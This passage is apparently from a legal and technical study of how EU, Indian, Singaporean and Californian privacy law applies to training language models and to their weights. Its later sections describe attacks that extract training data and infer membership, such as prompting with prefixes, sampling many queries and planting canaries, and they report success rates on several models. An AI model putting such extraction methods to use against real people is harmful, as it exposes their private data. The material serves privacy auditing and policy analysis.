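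The comparison must also be reconciled with the passage on mixed data in the later *Meta Platforms* judgment. One possible distinction is that Facebook linked the data it collected to individual accounts and used it to personalise advertising, whereas a developer training a general model does not try to learn about particular people. The distinction is sensible, but in the same judgment the Court treated the company's aim as irrelevant to whether Article 9 applies. Only the Court can settle this, and until it does, a developer relying on *GC and Others* takes a real risk.

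### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The higher regional court in Cologne accepted much of this argument in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. For users who had written about themselves on public profiles, the court relied on the exception in Article 9 for data that people manifestly made public. For other people mentioned in those posts, it drew on *GC and Others* and held that the ban takes effect only when the person asks Meta to remove the data.

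The second half of this reasoning helps developers most, because it covers the people for whom no exception is available, but it is also the more doubtful half. Someone whose friend has written about their depression may never learn of the post, let alone that Meta has trained on it. A request also comes too late to prevent training, and Article 9 does not require the person to object first.

The application was urgent, so the court made only a preliminary assessment. That assessment does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU or determine how the Court of Justice would rule. The developer in the insulin example would also find it harder than Meta to show that a writer chose to make a post public, because the developer has no account settings to use as evidence.

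### The proposed exemption for leftover data

The Digital Omnibus would give developers a written exception, so they would not have to argue by analogy. The Commission's text, quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would add a point (k) to Article 9(2) for processing "in the context of the development and operation" of AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they still found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent it from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching third parties.

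The member states narrowed the exemption. The table compares the Commission's version with the draft the Council of the EU circulated on 21 May 2026.

| | Commission | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of point (k) | Developing and operating AI | Only "incidental and residual" processing within that |
| When the developer finds sensitive data | Remove them | Erase them |
| When the data may stay | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort |
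| Continuing duties | Measures to avoid collection | Regular, documented checks that the measures work |

An introductory paragraph in the Council draft also excludes from the exemption any sensitive data that users type into a finished chatbot. It confirms that the exemption is unavailable if the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so a company training a diagnostic model on patient records would have to find another exception. It gives re-engineering a model to erase something it has memorized as an example of disproportionate effort.

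KIberblick reports that the position of 21 October keeps this structure. Sensitive data may remain in training data only incidentally. Companies must delete what they find or, if deletion is technically impossible, stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others. Like the rest of the Council's position, the exemption is not yet law.

Data protection authorities view this exemption more favourably than the Omnibus article on legitimate interest. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed its aim, subject to conditions. According to Osborne Clarke, they accepted that developers can't always avoid residual sensitive data. Stevens & Bolton note that they also wanted a clearer scope. The Council partly clarified it by adding "incidental and residual" to the article itself.

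Latvia objected on principle, warning in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that an exemption for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and could fragment the law. The objection has some force, because an AI developer would have a written exemption while a company building a conventional search index from the same crawl would still depend on *GC and Others*. The index does, however, make it easier to look someone up.

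A more practical weakness is that the duty to erase begins only when the developer "identifies" sensitive data. Under the Commission's version, a company that searched its training set less thoroughly would have less to erase. It would still have to take appropriate measures to avoid collecting such data, but it could dispute which measures were appropriate. The Council's requirement of regular checks reduces the incentive to search less. The requirement's effect would depend on whether regulators ask for measured results, such as the share of known sensitive pages that a filter catches, or accept a description of the filter.

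Neither version makes clear how a developer should classify text that is useful partly because it is personal. A general chatbot answers questions about diabetes better if it has learned from patients' accounts of living with the disease. The developer may well want a page that names someone who takes insulin, even though it does not need the name. Its legal position would be stronger if it first removed names and other identifying details and kept only the account of the illness, though the page would usually still be personal data.

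### The insulin posts under the three designs

The following results assume that each country's law applies to the developer and that the Indian Act is fully in force.

| Person and law | Original post | Stranger's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, GDPR | Health data; the exception for manifestly public data probably applies | Health data; the exception is harder to prove |
| Pune, DPDP Act | Outside the Act | Same consent requirement as for any other personal data |
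| Singapore, PDPA | No special ban, but health affects which purposes are reasonable and how much security the data need | Same |

The Lyon copy is more likely to qualify for this exception than the Pune copy is to qualify for India's exemption for self-published data. The GDPR defines personal data as information, and the Lyon writer did make the information public, whereas the Indian wording suggests that each copy counts separately. But the developer must prove that the exception applies, and a developer that has only the copy cannot tell whether the writer published the original. If the writer has since deleted the post, the developer may have no evidence left and would need to rely on the search-engine argument.

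Suppose instead that the stranger was the first to reveal that each of the three people takes insulin. In Lyon, the exception for manifestly public data would no longer apply. In Pune, the developer would probably need consent, as it would if the stranger had revealed the person's favourite restaurant. In Singapore, the developer could still use an openly accessible page without consent if it had a reasonable purpose.

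## Whether a trained model itself contains personal data

Once training ends, the developer can delete its copies of the six pages, but it keeps the weights and may run or distribute them for years. If the weights contain personal data, a company that holds a copy may have duties to the people concerned. If they don't, the law covers only the training set and the model's answers. None of the three laws mentions weights, and regulators have disagreed about them.

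### Hamburg's argument that weights are not personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, makes the fullest official case for leaving weights outside the GDPR. It begins with how a model splits text into tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and "ogen", the last of which also occurs in unrelated words. The name is not stored anywhere as a unit. Training only adjusts how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context, which in the authority's view reflects patterns of language and not facts about Mia Müller.

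The authority then turned to the EU Court of Justice's cases on personal data, involving items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. It argued that each of these pointed to a particular person or to something belonging to one, whereas tokens and the relationships between them do not. On this view the weights don't "relate" to anyone, so it doesn't matter who could identify a person from them.

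Hamburg also addressed the objection that researchers have made models repeat their training data. It argued that this usually takes a deliberate attack, and that confirming the result requires access to the original training data, because a model can produce a true-looking sentence by chance. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or requires disproportionate effort, and Hamburg thought both might be true of such an attack.

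The first argument would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since a text file stores names as reusable letters, and the letter M relates to nobody. The order of the letters relates to Mia Müller, so the useful question about a model is whether its weights reliably reproduce that order. Hamburg also reads the cases narrowly. The Court held that an exam answer relates to the candidate because of its content, purpose and effect, although it is not a placeholder for the candidate in the way that a vehicle number is for a car. A memorized sentence about someone's illness likewise relates to that person by its content.

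The second argument is better, but it depends on facts that change. Hamburg described extraction as something seen in fine-tuned models. But *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers also extracted hundreds of passages, some with names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. People can also come across personal data in a model's answer without attacking the model.

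The draft anonymisation guidelines that the EDPB published in July 2026 give some support to Hamburg's point about confirmation. In one example, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which. The Board does not count this as identification. A model that outputs a different illness each time someone asks about the person in Lyon would be similar. But if it outputs "insulin" every time, the consistency is itself evidence, and anyone can check the answer with a search engine while either page is online.

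In 2023, Denmark's authority had already reached Hamburg's conclusion that a model contains no personal data, comparing a model to a statistical report. It accepted that some attacks can re-identify people from a model and said that this would be a data breach, according to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion, because an attacker can hardly obtain personal data from a file that has none. Within Germany, the authority of Baden-Württemberg took a different view from Hamburg's in October 2024. It noted that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, so providers must assess whether others can extract personal data from a system, as A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* (2024) reports.

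### The EDPB's two conditions

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle whether a trained model itself contains personal data. The Board answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion guides national authorities, but courts may depart from it.

The Board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, it wrote, in a mathematical form that differs from the original but from which someone may still recover the information. A model is anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely, for any person whose data the developer used:

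- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, for example by analysing the weights
- that someone obtains personal data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

In applying the usual test of reasonably likely means, an authority must also consider people who were never supposed to have access.

Some models automatically fail the test for anonymity because their purpose is to supply personal data from training, such as a model that a company fine-tunes on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. The Board left other models to case-by-case assessment. Nolte and colleagues take the opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data are personal data. The Board did not write that, but it is probably the practical result for general chatbots. Users can ask such a chatbot when a well-known actor was born or who leads a country, and those people are data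 subjects too, so an ordinary question is enough for it to fail the second condition. Anonymity is a more realistic aim for a narrow model, such as one that sorts invoices or detects faults in machinery.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB expects authorities to examine how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. They should also check which attacks it tested, how often, and with what results. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that kind of attack. If the developer's documents do not show effective measures, an authority can find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

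"Insignificant for any data subject" does not settle whether the risk should be judged for each person separately or across the whole training set. Suppose that a training set describes 100 million people, and that for each of them there is a one-in-a-million chance that something about them can be extracted. The risk to any given person looks insignificant, but on average 100 people would be exposed. The Board's 2026 draft suggests that this model would fail the test, because a technique counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large set.

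### California, Singapore and India

Of these places, only California has a legislature that has addressed the question. AB 1008 amended the state's privacy act to provide that personal information can exist in various formats, and it has applied since 1 January 2025, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) shows that an early version of the bill listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" alongside compressed and encrypted files. Trade associations objected that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve information about an identifiable person. The bill's author disagreed, but agreed to change the wording to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

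The technology trade association CCIA (2024) joined a request for the governor to veto the bill even with the new wording, calling the phrase inaccurate and objecting that it left "AI systems" undefined. The second objection is fair because a system can include the interface, filters and a search tool as well as the model. The phrase therefore does not establish that the model's weights alone contain personal data.

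The phrase, read literally, also covers every chatbot. Nolte and colleagues point out that when a user asks a model to check the spelling of a CV, the model outputs personal data that it never stored. The sensible reading is that personal information can exist in such a system, so a company can't avoid the law just by keeping information in that form. Whether a particular system contains any is still a question of fact.

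AB 1008 probably matters little for models trained on the open web. The early version would also have stopped scraped data from counting as publicly available, but its author agreed to remove that part. Most information on open web pages therefore remains outside the state's definition of personal information, whatever its format. AB 1008 has more effect on a company that trains a model on its customers' private messages.

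Singapore's regulator has focused on who is responsible for what. Its June 2026 draft divided duties among model providers, companies that build systems on the models and companies that deploy those systems, and it covered people's requests to see and correct their data (DSCI, 2026). The final July guidelines also cover both subjects, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. DSCI's summary mentions no general rule on whether weights are personal data, so the better guide is the PDPA's definition of personal data, which depends on what the organisation itself can find out. A company that runs a model already has its customers' names and can type them in. If the model then outputs something it learned about one of them in training, the definition is arguably met.

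India has no rule on whether a trained model contains personal data, and neither the DPDP Act nor the 2025 Rules mention trained models. The Act defines "data" broadly, as a representation of information in a manner suitable for processing "by human beings or by automated means". Weights are meant for automated processing, so memorized text in them could count as data under this definition, but no court or regulator has considered the question.

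### Compressed files, encrypted files and statistics

Supporters of AB 1008 compared a language model to a ZIP file. The comparison has a mathematical basis, because a program that predicts text well can also compress it. The sender and the receiver both run the same model, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the model's predictions. For a given passage, this takes about

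extra bits = −Σ log₂ p(actual token),

which is the training loss added up over the passage and expressed in other units. Take a passage of 20 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, the sender must transmit about 66 bits. If the model has memorized the passage and gives each token 0.99, the sender needs to transmit only about 0.3 bits.

In the first case, most of the information specific to that passage is in the transmitted file, while in the second, almost all of it is in the weights. The bill's author argued that a business could use a model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, and should then have the same duties as if it had sent a compressed spreadsheet. That is true, but the example shows only that the compressed file is personal information. It does not establish whether the model is, because the model could also compress the records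 of people who were never in its training data.

A ZIP file also returns every document intact, which a model can't do. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The text is about 300 times larger than the model. Even if ordinary compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be 30 times too large to fit. Hamburg is therefore right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from the model. But the model could still store a fact about a particular person, because "takes insulin" needs only a few bytes. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to weights as something a developer may document, but a high ratio can't show that the model has memorized no personal data.

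Others have compared the weights to encrypted text. Hamburg answered that encryption converts each text into exactly one coded version, which the right key restores in full, whereas no key restores a model's training data. That is correct, but the law does not require full recovery, and one sentence about one identifiable person is enough. Encryption is still a poor comparison, because it hides the text from everyone without the key, while a model may reveal a memorized sentence to anyone who types its first few words.

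So the weights are statistics for most pages and an encoding for a few. The comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines, between models trained with and without one person's records, can show which pages are encoded. Suppose the model gives "insulin" a probability of 0.6 after the Lyon writer's name and the word "takes". If a model trained without the two Lyon pages gives it 0.02, the original model contains information about the writer from those pages. If both models give 0.02, the original contains none that this test can find. Training a second model for each person would be far too expensive, so auditors have to approximate the comparison.

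In a different test, Nolte and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". They concluded that the weights store personal data because the data could be edited there. When they worded the question differently, however, the edited model still answered "Trump". The experiment is good evidence against the claim that weights hold only general patterns of language. But the president's name appears very often on the web, so the result is weak evidence that weights also store data about a private person who appears on only two pages.

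Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, which is whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights were copies of those lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs used to train it. Neither ruling decides the data protection question, because copyright protects the way someone expressed something, and a model can reveal that a person takes insulin without repeating any phrase from the post that disclosed it.

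### Invented statements about real people

Models also make false statements about real people. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a named person in Singapore has diabetes, the answer is still personal data under the PDPA, whose definition includes untrue data. False data also counts as personal data under the GDPR and the DPDP Act, since both let people correct inaccurate data about themselves.

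When a model makes a false statement about a person, its weights may or may not contain that statement. The model may have memorized a false claim from a web page, in which case the weights hold it just as they would hold a true one. Or it may have generated the statement from general patterns. If a user insists on knowing which illness someone has, a model may name a common one, and it would do the same for a person who was never in the training data. The answer is then personal data that did not exist until the model produced it. A single reply often combines memorized and generated claims, such as a person's correct profession and a made-up illness.

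The EDPB's 2024 opinion and 2026 draft are hard to reconcile on guesses about people. At one point the opinion requires that no output of an anonymous model "relate to" the people whose data the developer used. Taken literally, a pure guess about someone in the training set would make the model personal data, while the same guess about a neighbour who wasn't in it would not. The draft avoids this by disregarding inferences from general knowledge, as in its example of the bank and the new loan applicant. The draft's approach is better because it separates what a model has retained about someone from what it makes up.

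Hamburg was therefore right that an answer can contain personal data without proving that the weights do, but wrong to treat this as true of every answer.

### Different results for different holders

Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. For a model, much depends on who has the weights. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website doesn't have them and sees only answers that have passed through an output filter. The developer can switch the filter off, try millions of prompts and read the exact probability of every token. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone from extracting personal data directly from the model. It also notes that a data protection authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.

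A filtered interface therefore does not make the weights anonymous for the developer. The website's users don't hold the model, so for them the only question is whether each answer contains personal data, and it is not quite accurate to call the model itself anonymous for them. Much the same is true of a business that connects to the model over the internet. But a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers can do nearly everything the developer can, except compare the results with the training set.

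*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes the relative approach further. It would assess a model from the position of the people who write the prompts and those who see the output. According to Francis and colleagues, the technology lawyer David Rosenthal argues in a similar analysis that a model contains no personal data for users whose prompts can't reasonably be expected to produce any, or who have no interest in identifying anyone.

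Suppose a company in Lyon downloads a general model and uses it only to sort invoices. The company holds no personal data from the model's training on Rosenthal's view. It probably does on the EDPB's view, since any employee could type in a name, and the 2026 draft warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people. The EDPB's view fits the GDPR's text better, because data can be personal if the person is merely identifiable. But it imposes duties on thousands of companies that will never ask their model about anyone, with little benefit to the people in the training data. Authorities could limit the burden by expecting little more from such companies than adequate security and a basic check of where the model came from.

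Most of these distinctions disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Under the Court's rule on onward transfers, the developer must then consider what the most capable recipient could extract with the filter removed and no one monitoring conversations.

### What depends on the answer

The table shows what follows under the GDPR, which has the most developed rules on these points.

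| Matter | Weights contain no personal data | Weights contain personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights on a server | No duties | Legal ground and security needed |
| Selling or publishing them | Like other software | Disclosure of personal data |
| Sending them outside the EU | No restriction | Rules on international transfers apply |
| Theft of the weights | Not in itself a data breach | Data breach, which the holder may have to report |
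| Requests for access or erasure | Cover the training set, prompts and answers | Cover the weights as well |
| Unlawful training | Does not affect use of the model | May make later use unlawful |

The last row matters most to companies that only deploy models. Hamburg held that only the developer is responsible for unlawful training. A company using the model would not have to investigate how it was trained, but would still have to handle prompts and answers lawfully and guard against extraction.

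According to the EDPB, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and goes on to use it, an authority must decide case by case how far the first breach affects the later use. If the later use relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against the developer in the balancing test. A company that deploys another developer's model must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and look more closely if its own use puts people at greater risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

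In the third situation, the developer trains the model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous. The Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect its use. An authority can still act against the unlawful training. It can fine the developer or order it to erase part or all of the training set and, if proportionate, the model too. National law may go further. The Board cites an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

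A person's own rights, such as the right of access, depend on whether the model contains data about that person. A general model may contain personal data because it can describe politicians, yet contain nothing about the person in Lyon. It is difficult for the developer to tell whether a model contains data about a particular person. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the developer could test the model with a structured set of prompts, or let the person propose some, and then explain that the results are only approximate. But the test can miss data about the person if the prompts are the wrong ones.

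Erasure raises the same difficulty. If the weights contain no personal data, a developer can respond by deleting the page from its training set and filtering out the answer. If the weights do contain personal data, a filter may not be enough. Filtering also requires the developer to keep the person's name on a block list, as Francis and colleagues note. California still appears to accept filters. The legislature's analysis of AB 1008 listed filtering inputs and outputs as one way to comply with a deletion request, along with leaving the data out of training, fine-tuning the model and changing its weights directly.

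Some of these consequences may seem out of proportion when nobody has extracted anything. KC and colleagues propose a middle position, in which memorization needs a legal justification from the start, but the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain or moves into a setting where the person did not expect it. This approach would suit penalties and security measures, which the GDPR already adjusts to the risk. It is less helpful for deciding whether a company needs a legal ground to keep the file, which is a yes-or-no question.

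### If the model has memorized the three posts

Suppose the model, when given the name of any of the three people, reliably adds that they take insulin. Under the EDPB's approach, the weights then contain health data about the person in Lyon. Any company that holds the weights and is subject to the GDPR needs both a legal ground and an exception from the ban on using sensitive data. The exception for information that people manifestly made public may cover this, but a company that only downloaded the weights has neither page and would struggle to prove that the exception applies.

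In Singapore, the developer probably needs no consent to keep or use the weights for a reasonable purpose, because of the exception for publicly available data. If the weights count as personal data, the developer must still protect them and respond to requests for access and correction.

India exempts personal data that people publish themselves, but it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that has memorized the data. The Act's definition of data suggests that every representation of a fact counts separately. If so, the weights are a new representation, which the person in Pune did not publish. Applied strictly, this reasoning would let a developer lawfully read the exempt post but require consent to keep a model that had memorized it. Even saving the page would create a new representation, so the exemption would be almost useless. A court would more likely extend the exemption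 to whatever a developer derives from the original post. The same sentence in the weights would then be exempt if the model learned it from the original and protected if it learned it from the copy, but the weights do not record which page it came from.

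## Measuring memorized personal data and what an audit must show

A developer that wants to show that its model has not memorized the three posts has to test it. Researchers use four main measures, and a model can pass one and fail another because they measure different things.

### Four measures of memorization

In verbatim extraction, a tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The beginning and the continuation are often 50 tokens each. Most published tests use greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable token at every step. This produces the same continuation every time, so the result for each passage is a yes or a no. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues published the GPT-2 results mentioned earlier, and in 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. Researchers have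 since mostly studied how often extraction succeeds, and for whose data.

Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore start from the probability q that a single query reproduces the passage. If queries are independent, at least one of n queries reproduces it with probability

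1 − (1 − q)^n.

The tester can compute q without running all n queries, because one pass through the passage gives the model's probability for each correct token, and q is the product of these probabilities. In one example, greedy decoding failed because the correct 37th token was the second most probable, yet random sampling would reproduce all 50 tokens in about 16% of attempts. The auditing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) uses this measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a newer type of model that does not generate text strictly from left to right.

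Canaries are invented strings that a developer plants in the training data, such as a made-up name followed by a random nine-digit number. After training, the tester ranks the planted number among all the numbers that could have stood there, from the most to the least probable according to the model. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank).

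With a billion possible numbers, a canary that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit. Canaries reveal nothing about real people, and the developer knows exactly how often each one appeared. But only the developer can plant them, and only before training, and the model may treat a random number differently from an ordinary sentence about insulin.

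Membership inference usually tests whether a model assigns a passage a higher probability than comparable text. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training passage a higher score than a random passage from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its own records, learning that someone's record was included would reveal that the person was a patient, as KC and colleagues point out. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation gives a milder example, in which someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

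### How many queries the law assumes

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's data from it is insignificant. But the likelihood rises with the number of queries, so it has no single value for a given model.

| Chance per query (q) | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
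| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the passage, it takes about 2,302 queries to have a 90% chance of seeing it. A curious neighbour might ask a chatbot ten questions, while someone who has downloaded the weights can run millions of queries. The EDPB has not said how many queries an authority should assume. Hayes and colleagues also decline to set a threshold, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for personal details. They suggest comparing n, the number of queries needed, with the number an attacker could make. A provider can restrict the latter by limiting how often each user may query the model, but this has no effect on people who have downloaded the weights.

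The formula also counts one correct answer among 999 wrong ones as a success. Under the EDPB's draft, however, a correct guess doesn't identify anyone if the person asking can't distinguish it from the wrong ones. That person can check a phone number by calling it, but usually can't check an illness. An auditor should therefore report how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives its most common wrong answer.

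Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, a failed US energy company, which became public during an investigation. Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, reproduced 1.3% of the continuations under greedy decoding. With random sampling and enough queries, the share rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-weight version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from an ordinary user. Random sampling from the smaller model needed more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy result, even when a 50% chance of extracting a passage was enough to count it.

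With so many attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on emails that were not in the model's training data. After 500,000 queries per passage, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails, so luck explains little of the result.

### Tests on contact details

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested the Pythia models on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the models' training data. When given the text that preceded each item, the model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses but only 3.3% of the US phone numbers without a country code. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of all items.

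In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results prove memorization. They tested the multilingual mGPT models on contact details in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came when the preceding text already contained much of the answer, for example a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they counted only cases with little overlap between the preceding text and the answer, the rate fell almost to zero. The model could also produce correct email addresses that it had never seen, because many people's email addresses combine their first and last names.

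Luo and colleagues are right that testers should control for such hints, but their results do not show that Pythia was guessing. Before any control, mGPT's rate for email addresses was about one-eighteenth of Pythia's, so the models or their training data must differ in some other way. Hints also matter less for the insulin posts, because nobody can tell from a name that a person takes insulin. If a model consistently identifies who does, it probably learned this from a page.

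Developers also test their own models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that an automated detector found no personal information in the outputs that Google classed as memorized. This is more reassuring about formats the detector recognises, such as card numbers, than about a sentence describing someone's illness, which is harder to detect. The report also found that approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization. An audit that looks only for exact copies would miss most near-copies, which can reveal a diagnosis just as well.

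### A test on medical records

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test on health data in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of US family doctors. They chose patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and a past abortion. They varied how much the person questioning the model already knew about the patient.

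Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age and occupation, could infer a diagnosis barely better than chance. But when the model was given the routine details on an appointment reminder, 95.9% of its outputs contained text copied from the patient's notes. Among outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, the AUC for distinguishing patients who had it from those who didn't was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

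A model can also guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. The researchers separated guesses from memorization by comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The two groups' results were the same with public facts alone. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, so that part of the leak came from their records. This method is a practical substitute for the one in the EDPB's draft, which compares data with and without one person's records, because it needs a group of similar people but no second model.

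Raw counts of copied text would have exaggerated the leak. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms that a patient does not have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. But doctors often copy old notes into new ones, which gives a model several chances to memorize the same private fact.

The figures are close to a worst case. The researchers left names in the notes, selected patients with sensitive diagnoses and tested the model before it had been trained to decline requests. The case of a general chatbot trained on trillions of words, including one post about insulin, is very different. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) offers similar tests for models trained on de-identified, structured health records, with particular attention to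 vulnerable patient groups.

### What membership inference and capacity can show

The strongest membership tests compare the audited model with many similar models, some trained with the passage and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on ordinary web text. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test was more successful when training data was repeated, reaching an AUC of 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights trained ten times on the same data.

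Membership detection and extraction were almost unrelated. Of the 1,000 passages that the test most confidently identified as training data, 713 were. But even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 queries for a 90% chance of success. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from detected membership that the model will disclose anything, or from a failed extraction that the passage was absent from training.

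An outside auditor can't train thousands of copies of a commercial model. Tests that need less computation perform much worse. Luo and colleagues tried eight of them on passages containing email addresses and found AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The person in Lyon could hardly use such a result to prove that a developer had trained on the post. The developer's records of its sources would be far better evidence.

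In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) explain why it is so hard to detect whether a passage was in a model's training data. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On ordinary text, models memorized specific passages until they reached this limit, then relied increasingly on general patterns. The researchers predict that most modern models have seen too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether the average passage was included.

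Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits on a task with random labels. None of these figures can show that a model holds no personal data. At 3.6 bits per weight, 100 billion weights could hold about 45 gigabytes, enough for billions of short facts about people. A finding about the average passage is also weak evidence about the unusual passages that are most likely to identify someone.

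The same researchers measure how much a model has memorized about a passage by comparing the passage's probability under that model with its probability under a reference model that represents general knowledge. In the earlier example, where the two Lyon pages raised the probability of "insulin" from 0.02 to 0.6, the difference is log₂(0.6/0.02), or about 4.9 bits. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on more data as the reference. If that larger model had memorized the same post, the method would count a private fact as general knowledge. An auditor therefore needs a reference model that was not trained on the person's pages.

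### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests can find only what testers look for, whereas differential privacy limits what any test could find. During training, the developer caps how much each item can affect an adjustment to the weights, and adds random noise. The usual guarantee for language models is the inequality given earlier for anonymised data, with a very small allowance δ added on the right. Let R be all the trained models for which a membership test concludes that the developer used the item. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. It follows that

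true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Google applied this method to a whole pretraining run (VaultGemma Team, *VaultGemma*, 2025). It trained a model with one billion weights on a data set of 13 trillion tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of items not used in training can detect at most 7.4% of the items that were used. This limit holds for every test, even one run by someone who has the weights.

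But VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, while data protection law protects a person. If two sequences mention the same person, the general guarantee for both together has twice the ε.

| Sequences about the person | ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | Practically no limit |

These are upper limits, and a real test would probably do much worse. Still, the formal protection for the person in Lyon, who appears on two pages, is already weak. It may be weaker than the number of pages suggests, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate item. A developer could protect people instead of sequences by grouping all the text about each person, but it would first have to work out which pages concern the same person. To do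 that, it would need the kind of index of people that data minimisation discourages.

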